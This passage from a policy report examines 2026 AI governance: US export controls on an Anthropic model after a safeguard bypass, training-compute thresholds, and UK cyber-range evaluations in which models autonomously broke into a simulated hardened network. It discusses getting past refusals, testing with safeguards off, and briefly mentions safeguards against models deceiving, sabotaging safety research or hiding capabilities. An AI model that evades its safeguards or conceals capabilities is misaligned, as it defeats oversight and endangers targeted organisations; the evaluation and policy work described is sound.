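A more basic problem is that using a model may not count as exporting it. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as sending it to that person's country. But someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer, not the model weights. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. The bill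 would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) offers the best case for the order. Export rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so a model's answers might qualify if they help someone build a cyberweapon. Rozenshtein considers the legal framework plausible on its face but doubts that it justified a ban on all foreign access. The *Harvard Law Review* essay replies that the letter covered the models themselves and did not mention particular answers.

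No court ruled on the matter. A legal technology company with staff in Canada sued on 23 June and dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. If the department sends another such letter, its recipient will face the same uncertainty.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

Lutnick's letter gave the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence as the reason, but in public, officials talked more about the safeguards. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks wrote that the flaw had breached the barrier between the consumer product and Mythos's unrestricted hacking abilities. By his account, the administration asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and acted reluctantly after Amodei refused. Bracy reports in *The global implications of the White House's export controls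 on Anthropic* that a senior official told Politico the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours". Another official said that no other model on the market had reached Mythos's level, which would explain why the government left competitors alone.

According to a report based on unnamed sources, officials also suspected that a group linked to China had already used the bypass. Nobody has published evidence for this, and Anthropic said the White House never raised it.

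Anthropic objected the same night in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter gave no details of the security concern, and the company had received only verbal evidence. Anthropic described the flaw as narrow and the software vulnerabilities it exposed as minor, already known and findable by other public models. Anthropic's teams and outside testers, including the US and UK governments, had together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a method that unlocked a wide range of dangerous abilities. The company argued that if one narrow bypass justified a recall, no developer could release a new model. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the problem.

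In Anthropic's own tests, later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to demonstrate one attack, and every model Anthropic tried could reproduce the demonstration. About 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the administration to lift the controls. They argued that the models were good at finding flaws but not uniquely so, and that the order had taken good tools away from defenders.

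The tests were Anthropic's own, and it had a lot of money at stake. But they are specific enough for someone with Amazon's report to repeat, and the government has published no comparable results. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and followed the government's own assessment of the risks. Asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026). He also confirmed that the letter had not gone through an interagency review, which he said the law did not require.

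Part of the disagreement was about what should count as dangerous. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes between controlling a model because it adds to what an adversary can already do and controlling it because it has a sensitive capability at all. Anthropic's argument was of the first kind. If attackers can get the same help elsewhere, withdrawing one model averts only a small share of the loss, so the decision threshold rises. Hoefer also takes the second view seriously, because nobody can recall a capability once it has spread, and a government that waits for proof may act too late.

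Officials could have read the finding either way, and there was no published standard for choosing between the readings. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The standard would score a bypass by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easy it is to turn into a real attack and how easy it is for others to find.

### What persuaded the department to lift the controls

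The best evidence is in Lutnick's letters to Anthropic, which reporters saw, and in the company's account. In the letter of 26 June, Lutnick wrote that the talks had "yielded significant progress", that the department had evaluated the "diversion risks" and that he had found appropriate safeguards in place for the approved users. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) said it was unclear how the company had addressed the original concerns. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list of users at any time.

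In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick said Anthropic had promised to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards and releases for current and future models, and report malicious activity. A Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*, quotes the passage. Lutnick added on social media that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026).

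Anthropic says it trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses harmless requests more often. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to the company, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

If that is an accurate report of CAISI's view, the strength of the safeguards cannot fully explain the change of policy, because the old safeguards were already in place when the government imposed the controls. The deciding factor could have been the new filter, which closed the gap that had alarmed officials, or the promises, which gave them something they had lacked. The cost of keeping a major American product offline may have mattered too. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick on 18 June what criteria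 he would use to rescind the order. An answer would do more to settle why the policy changed than any of the published statements do.

### Where the information came from

Very little of the information behind these decisions reached officials because a reporting law required it.

| Decision | Information that came first | Who supplied it | Did a reporting law require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning to banks, 7 April | What Mythos Preview could do | Anthropic, in private talks | No; California required only a public report by the time of release |
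| Executive order, 2 June | The same, with independent tests | Anthropic; UK AI Security Institute | Only the public report in California |
| Request to cut off a telecommunications company, around the end of May | Who had access to Mythos | Anthropic, reportedly | No |
| Export controls, 12 June | A way round Fable 5's safeguards, after earlier concerns about access | Amazon and perhaps others | No |
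| Exemption and withdrawal, 26 and 30 June | The new filter, test results and promises | Anthropic; CAISI | No |

California's SB 53 came closest, because its definition of a release appears to cover giving a model to the Glasswing partners, which would have made a transparency report due on launch day. That would have been too late for Bessent to prepare a meeting for that day. The 2023 federal order, since revoked, had required developers to send officials their red-team results.

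SB 53 would not have covered Amazon's warning in any case, because it requires developers to report incidents involving their own models, mostly after harm has occurred. Amazon had found a weakness in another company's product during a test. None of the three state acts requires a developer to report who has access to a model, though this information strained relations with the administration before Fable 5 came out.

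Reporting laws are still useful. Anthropic had good reasons to brief officials about Mythos Preview, since it needed their help to organize the defence and could expect trouble if it surprised them, but another developer might keep quiet. The June episode may also have made developers less willing to be open with the government. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the directive could have this effect. Kessler drew the opposite lesson, telling Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the voluntary process. Both effects are plausible, and a legal duty to report would matter most if Murphy is right.

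The sample is also tiny. One administration made all these decisions within three months, and they all concern one developer and one kind of capability. The sample includes only public actions, so it leaves out any cases where officials read a report and did nothing, or acted in secret.

Politics probably explains part of what happened. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the administration had labelled the company a "supply chain risk". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export controls. Officials complained to Axios about the company's attitude as well as its safeguards, though one insisted that the Pentagon dispute was unrelated. A comparison with GPT-5.5 might help show whether politics mattered, since Axios had reported in May that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview, and the government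 never restricted GPT-5.5. But officials maintained that no competitor had reached Mythos's level, and the threshold is classified, so outsiders cannot tell whether Axios or the officials were right.

Hostility to Anthropic cannot be the whole explanation, because the administration had approved the company's list of 111 partners and, later in June, asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Politics is a more plausible explanation for the 90-minute deadline and the order's breadth than for the government's interest in hacking.

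In all these accounts, officials reacted to what a model could do, how well its safeguards worked and who could use it. None of the accounts mentions training compute, which determines which developers must report under the state laws.

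## Training compute

Training compute is the easiest disclosed variable to calculate. A developer needs only the number of parameters in the model, which are the values that training adjusts, and the number of tokens, or pieces of words, that the model processes in training. The usual approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training compute can be estimated as C ≈ 6ND, where C is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The factor is six because each parameter takes about two operations per token to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, N counts only those.

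A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 40 trillion tokens therefore takes

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The model's training compute is nearly ten times the European Union's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations, but 4% below the threshold of 10^26 in California, New York and Illinois. Training the model on another 1.7 trillion tokens would take it over the higher threshold.

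Someone who does not know N and D can estimate training compute from the hardware instead. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that an Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations. If the chips average 40% of full speed, training the example model on 100,000 of them would take about 13 weeks.

The formula covers pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then train the model further, increasingly by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for completing tasks. The state laws count this later training. Heim and Koessler would leave it out because it usually added only about 1% when they wrote, and because developers repeat it many times for one model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, reports that observers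 put it at 10 to 20% of the total by the following year. At 10%, the example model's total would be 1.07 × 10^26, enough for the state laws to cover it.

The EU's guidance also counts compute used to generate synthetic training data. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise the harder question of whether a developer should count compute from a failed training run that it restarts from an earlier point, or from running a model that keeps learning after release. They expect states to give different answers and some developers to keep their totals just below the threshold.

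### What the figure does well

Before training starts, a developer knows roughly how much compute a model will take, because it has to reserve the chips and pay for them. Heim and Koessler estimate that the chips for a 10^26 run cost about $70 million at 2024 prices, and those for a 10^25 run about $7 million. Under EU law, the two-week period for notifying the AI Office can start as soon as a provider learns that a model will meet the threshold, according to the recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. A notice can therefore arrive during training, earlier than any test result, because testing requires a finished model.

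A large training run is also hard to hide from the company that rents out the chips. A cloud provider can see how many chips a customer is using and for how long, without seeing the model or its data. This check is weaker for a developer such as Google, which owns its data centres. Based on experience with an earlier AI law in New York, Bommasani and colleagues warn that a law may have little effect if companies decide for themselves whether it covers them.

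When a developer keeps a model's training compute secret, outsiders can only estimate it. The research group Epoch AI infers some models' compute from their benchmark scores, and these estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. With that error, an estimate of 9.6 × 10^25 operations could correspond to a true figure anywhere from 4.4 × 10^25 to 2.1 × 10^26, so it can't establish whether the model is above the state threshold.

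Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have been trained with more than 10^26 operations. Few organisations could afford a training run of that size, so a law that set its threshold there did not cover universities or most start-ups.

### Why compute is a poor guide to one model

The events of June 2026 show the limits of training compute as a disclosure. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had the same training compute when the Commerce Department lifted its export controls as when it imposed them. A compute report would not have covered Anthropic's new filter or its promises.

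Even without safeguards, training compute is only indirectly linked to risk. According to Heim and Koessler, more compute tends to improve a model's predictions, better predictions tend to bring more capabilities, and more capabilities tend to bring more risk. Each of these relationships is loose, and several developments have weakened them further.

Gains in algorithmic efficiency let developers get the same capability from less compute. If efficiency tripled every year, a capability that took 10^26 operations in one year would take about 1.1 × 10^25 two years later. The best recent evidence comes from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. In December 2026 he wrote that most Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations, and in many cases far less, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*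 (2026). By comparison, Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3, a much weaker model from early 2025, took 4.6 × 10^26.

According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, McCandlish's total includes reinforcement learning. The models below the compute threshold are therefore not "frontier models" under the state laws, which do not require transparency reports for them. A commenter replied that "most" does not rule out Mythos and Fable being above the threshold. If Mythos Preview, the model that alarmed the Treasury, was below it, California's law did not require a report on that model.

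Efficiency gains may not help all developers equally. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods work better the more compute a developer has. In his invented example, a technique makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a very large one four times as efficient. Compute could then remain a reasonable way to identify leading developers even as it becomes a worse guide to what their models can do.

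Reinforcement learning has weakened the link too. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published data on pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. OpenAI had proposed using this measure to limit the pace of development. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) argues that it misses what reinforcement learning adds. According to a Japanese summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on a capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 also had about the same loss as each other but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either but scored 137, below o1.

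These figures measure loss and do not show how much compute the reinforcement learning took, so a law that counted all of that compute might still catch some of these gains. But regulators can no longer predict a model's capabilities from its size as well as they could when progress came mainly from larger pre-training runs. At that time, they could roughly foresee the next advance by tracking chips and energy, according to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025).

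A model's abilities also depend on the compute it uses to answer. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, did better on many tasks when it had longer to work on them, and other developers soon copied the method. A user can also run hundreds of copies of a small model together. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM 5.3, a model whose weights anyone can download, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model's training compute is the same whether a user spends $10 on an attack or $1,000. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than that of any earlier transformative technology.

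Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger one's answers, can pass on abilities with very little additional compute. Pre-training a model with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 1.8 × 10^24 operations. Training it on another 10 billion tokens of a stronger model's answers adds only 1.8 × 10^21, a thousandth as much, and the total is well below both thresholds. Counting the larger model's training compute as well would close this gap, but it could make the rules apply to anyone who trained a small model on a chatbot's output.

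Small models catch up with larger ones quickly. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that OpenAI's o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding within months of o1's release, though distillation may be only part of the reason. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's mini models were probably below even the EU's compute threshold.

### How many models exceed each line

If earlier trends continue, many more models will soon exceed both training compute thresholds. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts the number above 10^26 FLOP, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts the number above 10^25 FLOP.

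| Line | Date | Models above it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | Mid-2025 (count) | 33, with 22 more uncertain | Epoch AI |
| 10^25 | End of 2028 (forecast) | 103 to 306 | *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* |
| 10^26 | Start of 2027 (forecast) | About 30; 10 to 80 in other scenarios | Epoch AI |
| 10^26 | 2030 (forecast) | About 235; 61 to 528 in other scenarios | Epoch AI |

Epoch AI includes only notable, publicly announced models and does not count later versions of the same model separately. Its main forecast for 10^26 assumed that the largest training runs would keep growing 4.6-fold a year. McCandlish's statement suggests that the actual number for 2027 could be nearer the low end, although it covers only one developer.

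As algorithms improve, dangerous models need less compute, which gives legislators a reason to lower the compute threshold. But chips are also getting cheaper, so more small developers can afford a training run of any given size, which is a reason to raise it. The European Commission can amend its threshold without a new law, whereas California's SB 53 requires only a yearly reassessment, according to the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank.

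### Compute, company or capability

Most defenders of compute thresholds want to use them only as an initial screen. Heim and Koessler would use compute to choose which models to examine, and the results of the examination to decide what the developer must do. They compare this to how American environmental regulators check whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before studying a site closely. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise advises against basing high-stakes decisions directly on compute. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) acknowledges that compute is an imperfect measure but supports its use because it makes potentially dangerous systems easy to identify in advance.

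Ball and Ramakrishnan think compute is becoming too poor a proxy even for deciding which companies a law covers. They would cover any company that spends, or plans to spend, more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced general-purpose AI. The company would have to report dangerous capabilities in any of its models, however it trained them. The law could also cover risks not tied to any one model, such as a rival stealing the company's algorithms. Nobody would have to decide when an updated model counts as new.

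Bommasani and colleagues are wary of company thresholds based on general measures of size, such as the number of employees. They point to DeepSeek, a small Chinese company that built very influential models, and to large firms in other industries that are only trying AI out. A threshold based only on AI research spending would exclude those large firms but could still miss a small developer. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a company could pay for several training runs of 10^26 operations, plus a good deal of staff and experiments, for far less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer if dangerous capabilities spread to many smaller developers. They are less worried about companies splitting up their accounts to avoid the threshold, because courts and bank regulators already know how to treat related companies as one.

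The state laws combine both approaches by applying their heavier duties only to developers that exceed a revenue threshold as well as a compute threshold. Revenue is a weaker test than research spending because a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell could train a very capable model and still avoid those duties.

Others would define frontier models by what they can do. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to direct CAISI, the federal testing body, to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and keep it current. Capabilities are closest to what officials care about, and the June executive order already takes this approach for hacking. But developers learn what a model can do only during or after training. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a developer has less reason to look for dangerous abilities if finding them would subject it to the law. A compute or spending threshold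 can reduce that problem by requiring tests before anyone knows the results.

McCandlish's disclosure strengthens the case for a threshold based on company spending, at least when the alternative is a compute threshold as high as 10^26. A spending threshold would cover all of a large developer's models, including those trained with less compute. A compute threshold is still useful for finding a developer that spends little overall but has started one unusually large run. The EU's lower threshold is probably better for that purpose, though officials would have more models to sort through. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) similarly calls compute "a screen, not a definition of risk" and proposes pairing it with capability tests and checks for later training that changes what a model can do.

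### Decisions that compute could change

A compute report can help a government decide which models to test, even if it has no value for a release decision. Suppose developers release 100 models in a year, two of them are dangerous, and officials have time to test 20. If officials choose at random, they will test 0.4 dangerous models on average. If both dangerous models are among the 40 with the most compute, choosing 20 at random from those 40 raises the average to 1. If better algorithms let developers train one of the dangerous models with too little compute to reach the top 40, the average falls to 0.5, which is barely better than choosing from all 100. Compute reports also add little when officials already know to test a model, such as OpenAI's next one.

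Advance notice of training runs could help an agency decide how many testers to hire. If one evaluation takes 12 weeks of one person's work and each tester works 45 weeks a year, the agency needs eight testers to evaluate 30 models a year and about 21 to evaluate 80. An agency that waits for the models to come out will hire too late. *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* (Mulani and Whittlestone, 2023) suggests that developers report their compute plans at least a month before training. A month is enough to reassign staff but probably not to recruit them, so quarterly plans like those in the abandoned US rule would be more useful. Governments could also use such plans to forecast capabilities, though they would need other information as well.

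For hiring and for following a company's progress, its total compute may be more informative than the figure for one model. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* publicly breaks down how the company allocates its compute, and Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures.

Compute records can also show inspectors where to look for undeclared training. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that large data centres give auditors anonymised reports of how their chips are used. If these reports did not match the declared runs, an inspector would have a reason to visit. Auditors could also send coded challenges to chips at random. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an undeclared run.

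Most of the places to search are in the United States, which has received 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022, according to Bogaart and colleagues. About 10% went to China, but official records miss some chips. Stewart cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved about $3 billion worth to China through Malaysia.

Inspections become harder as capable models need less compute. A training run of 10^25 operations takes about 10,000 A100s for 13 weeks, a tenth of the chips that a run of 10^26 would need in the same time, so inspectors would have to watch many more sites. In a forum post, backslashN calls this bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters. Inspectors also need a legal right to enter data centres, which the state reporting laws do not give them. The EU has one remedy that does not depend on the developer's cooperation, because the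 Commission can designate models that nobody has reported, according to *AI Act Documents*.

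## Results of dangerous-capability evaluations

Dangerous-capability evaluations directly test what a model can do, while training compute is only a rough indicator. Officials reacted to this kind of information in the spring of 2026, when they learned what Mythos Preview could do. But the same model can pass or fail depending on how testers set it up, so an official needs to know how the testers got a result before acting on it.

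### From a threat to a score

Testers start with a threat, a specific way someone could use the model to cause harm. In Zero Energy, the hardest cyber test the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has built, the threat is an attacker who has a model break into a well-defended company without human help.

The testers then build a task that stands in for the threat. AISI spent five months on a simulated network for a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the design, which the security company SpecterOps helped to build and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review. The network has separate account systems for offices, administrators and researchers, and software on its computers looks for malicious activity. Earlier AISI networks had contained a weakness for the model to find, but AISI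 planted none in this one.

Next, the testers try to get the model to do its best, which they call elicitation. A model with poor tools or too little time may fail at something it could otherwise do. AISI gave each model an objective, a connection to the network, and a computer running Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with hacking tools. The models had no login details or hints.

The testers also have to decide whether to leave the safeguards on. A test with safeguards on shows what an ordinary customer could do with the model. AISI switched the safeguards off, so its tests show what someone could do after stealing the model's weights or finding a way round its refusals.

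A model solved Zero Energy if it recovered the scrambled password of the main administrator account in the research part of the network. This made scoring simple, because nobody had to judge the quality of an answer.

Inferring real danger from the score is the hardest step. Zero Energy had no security staff to detect and respond to an attack. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. But the network had none of the old, neglected systems that make many real companies easier to attack. AISI added that better tools, a bigger budget or a human guiding the model could improve the results.

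### The December 2026 results

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) came out on 1 December. It covers three OpenAI models.

| Model | Runs that solved Zero Energy | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra ended early because of a technical problem. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Both successful models did original security research, forming hypotheses, running experiments and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier tests. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the network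 to hold for much longer.

In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company. AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack, according to gentic.news. Within about seven months, models went from sometimes completing an attack on a weakly defended network to reliably completing one on a hardened network.

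Irregular, a private testing company, also found a large improvement in tests it ran with OpenAI. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, still fewer than half but up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the level above "High" in its Preparedness Framework, the document in which it commits to safety measures. A model qualifies as "Critical" if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

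Zero Energy closely resembles the second, except that it has no defenders, and AISI said its results supported the rating. The results provide much less evidence about the first, because they come from one simulated network rather than many real systems.

### What the number of attempts can show

Suppose a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails all n of them is (1 − p)^n. The highest success rate still compatible with n failures, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

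p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For ten failures this is about 26%, so a tester who reports "no successes in ten attempts" has not ruled out a model that succeeds a quarter of the time. The table shows how many failures it takes to rule out lower success rates, and what each rate would mean for an attacker who can keep trying.

| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate not ruled out | Chance of at least one success in 20 tries at that rate |
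|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | More than 99% |
| 20 | 14% | 95% |
| 59 | 5% | 64% |
| 299 | 1% | 18% |

Even a 5% success rate gives an attacker with 20 tries a 64% chance of getting in at least once (1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64). Those tries would cost $3,360 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median. Alert security staff may notice an attacker after one try, but the attacker can also try 20 different companies.

By the same method, 12 successes in 12 attempts mean that GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on Zero Energy is at least 78%, at 95% confidence. If GPT-5.6 Sol also had 12 attempts, its true rate could be as high as 22%, so the gap between the two would still be real. But all the runs attacked the same network, with the same misconfigured router. They are good evidence of how reliably the model beats that network, but only a sample of one for networks in general.

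Smaller gaps in success rates are often weak evidence of a difference in capability. A later version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the earlier version, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. If the two versions were equally capable and had nine successes between them, a gap at least that large would occur about 37% of the time.

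In a separate set of hacking puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on the hardest level and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%. AISI said the difference was within the margin of error, according to ProPakistani's *GPT 5.5 Reportedly Ahead of Anthropic’s Hyped Up Mythos in Cybersecurity Test* (2026). A rule with a 70% threshold would have restricted GPT-5.5 but not Mythos Preview.

Repeated tries also matter for safeguards. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests that used tricks to get past refusals, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the tries were independent, a user who made 20 would have an 83% chance of getting at least one answer from GPT-6 Astra. But a whole attack needs many answers, and OpenAI also monitors risky accounts across conversations, so the user might lose access before getting them. A refusal rate is therefore a poor estimate of how often the safeguards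 would stop an attack.

### What to ask for in a test report

An official can't do any of these calculations with only a score or a rating such as "High". A usable report needs at least the following details.

| Detail | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and test date | Later training can change the result, as it may have done for Mythos Preview |
| State of the safeguards | A score with safeguards off does not show what customers can do, and a score with them on does not show what a thief could do |
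| Tools, instructions, starting access and budget | A failure may be due to the set-up, and a success may depend on help that an attacker would not have |
| Attempts and successes on each task, including abandoned runs | A percentage alone hides how uncertain it is, and a tester could leave out inconvenient runs |
| Human baseline | If a skilled person can do the task in an hour, the model adds little for skilled attackers, though it may add a lot for beginners |
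| Differences from real conditions | Officials need to know whether there were defenders, current patches and real users |

A model that fails a task with $50 of computing may succeed with $500, so a series of results at rising budgets is more useful than one result. Stormbreaker, a testing tool from the US Department of Energy, similarly lets users change one part of the set-up at a time, such as the prompt or the tools, and make a task harder until the model fails.

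Even a very good report will not tell an official how likely a release is to cause serious harm. The worked example of a release decision assumed a known false positive rate, but nobody has seen enough dangerous and safe models to measure that rate for Zero Energy.

Attacks have also followed test scores only loosely. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that by September 2026 software makers had issued patches at record rates, but observers had seen no comparable rise in attacks. Two months later the NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-driven attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers exploited well-known weaknesses, often with cheap open models. Restricting the highest-scoring models would probably not have prevented those attacks.

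### How governments responded to Zero Energy

Britain's NCSC responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, warning organisations to reassess their risks. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* summarises the advice as disconnecting whatever does not need to be on the internet and patching the rest within hours instead of days. Any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date. The NCSC thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British companies' networks, especially those that fall short of its security standards, but cautioned that the test did not prove AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation.

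AISI's reporting suggests that open-weight models, which anyone can download, are four to six months behind the leading ones, so the NCSC expects them to reach a similar level during 2027. After that, defenders cannot count on OpenAI's safeguards, because attackers could use an open-weight model and remove its safeguards.

The agency said none of its advice was new, so the test result changed the urgency of the advice more than its content. The result still counts as a trigger if companies patch sooner because of it.

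The result is harder to connect to spending. On 30 November, the day before AISI published it, the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, announced a cabinet committee on AI and a rapid review of government departments' cyber defences. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) also mentions another £500 million for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences and protecting public services. Ministers may have known about Zero Energy, since AISI had finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra on 13 November. But the announcement cited a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions and the prospect of AI that improves itself.

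No government is publicly known to have restricted either Astra model because of the test. In June, by contrast, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the Trump administration's request, as AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reported. GPT-5.6 Sol later failed every attempt at Zero Energy. American officials may have examined the Astra models privately and found the safeguards good enough, or defenders may have had more time to prepare. Either way, the score alone can't explain which model faced restrictions.

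OpenAI reacted before any government publicly did. In August it delayed Astra's release after the model reached critical hacking ability in safety tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). At the time, the company was preparing defenders for autonomous attacks, and it gave vetted defenders a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer restrictions.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

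California had an early chance to act on a developer's own rating. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first to reach "High" for cybersecurity under the company's framework. The framework called for special safeguards on models with high cyber risk, to prevent them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards, violating the requirement in California's SB 53 that developers follow their own frameworks.

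*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI denied any violation. The company said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI's tests and experts had found that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, but the company said it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy and relied on indirect tests.

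Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear passage before the release.

A representative of California's Attorney General said the office was committed to enforcing the law but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. One may well have been under way, but outsiders could see no response to the rating itself.

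Both sides agreed that the model had reached "High" but disagreed about what OpenAI had promised to do at that point. A clearer promise and an accepted test of autonomy would have settled the dispute, but a more precise test of hacking ability would not have. Even a successful case would have led to a fine for breaking the promise, without any finding on whether the release was dangerous.

### Why biology and loss of control are harder

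Cyber tests have two practical advantages. Testers can safely carry out the whole attack on a simulated network, and defenders can act on a warning. For example, a hospital can patch its systems, which makes it safer whichever model an attacker uses.

Testers cannot safely let a model help someone make a dangerous pathogen, so they use substitutes, such as expert-level questions, harmless laboratory tasks, or trials that compare beginners with and without the model. A model may score well on questions without being much help to someone who lacks laboratory skills. The trials resemble the real threat more closely, but they need volunteers and can take weeks. A harmless task may also be easier or harder than the dangerous one.

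A worrying biological result is also harder for governments to act on. They can pay for vaccines or require companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA, but these measures take much longer than a software patch and are worth considering regardless of what any one model can do. Restricting the model is more direct, but most governments lack the legal power to do it. Officials may also be unable to explain their decision fully, since details of what the model got right could help an attacker.

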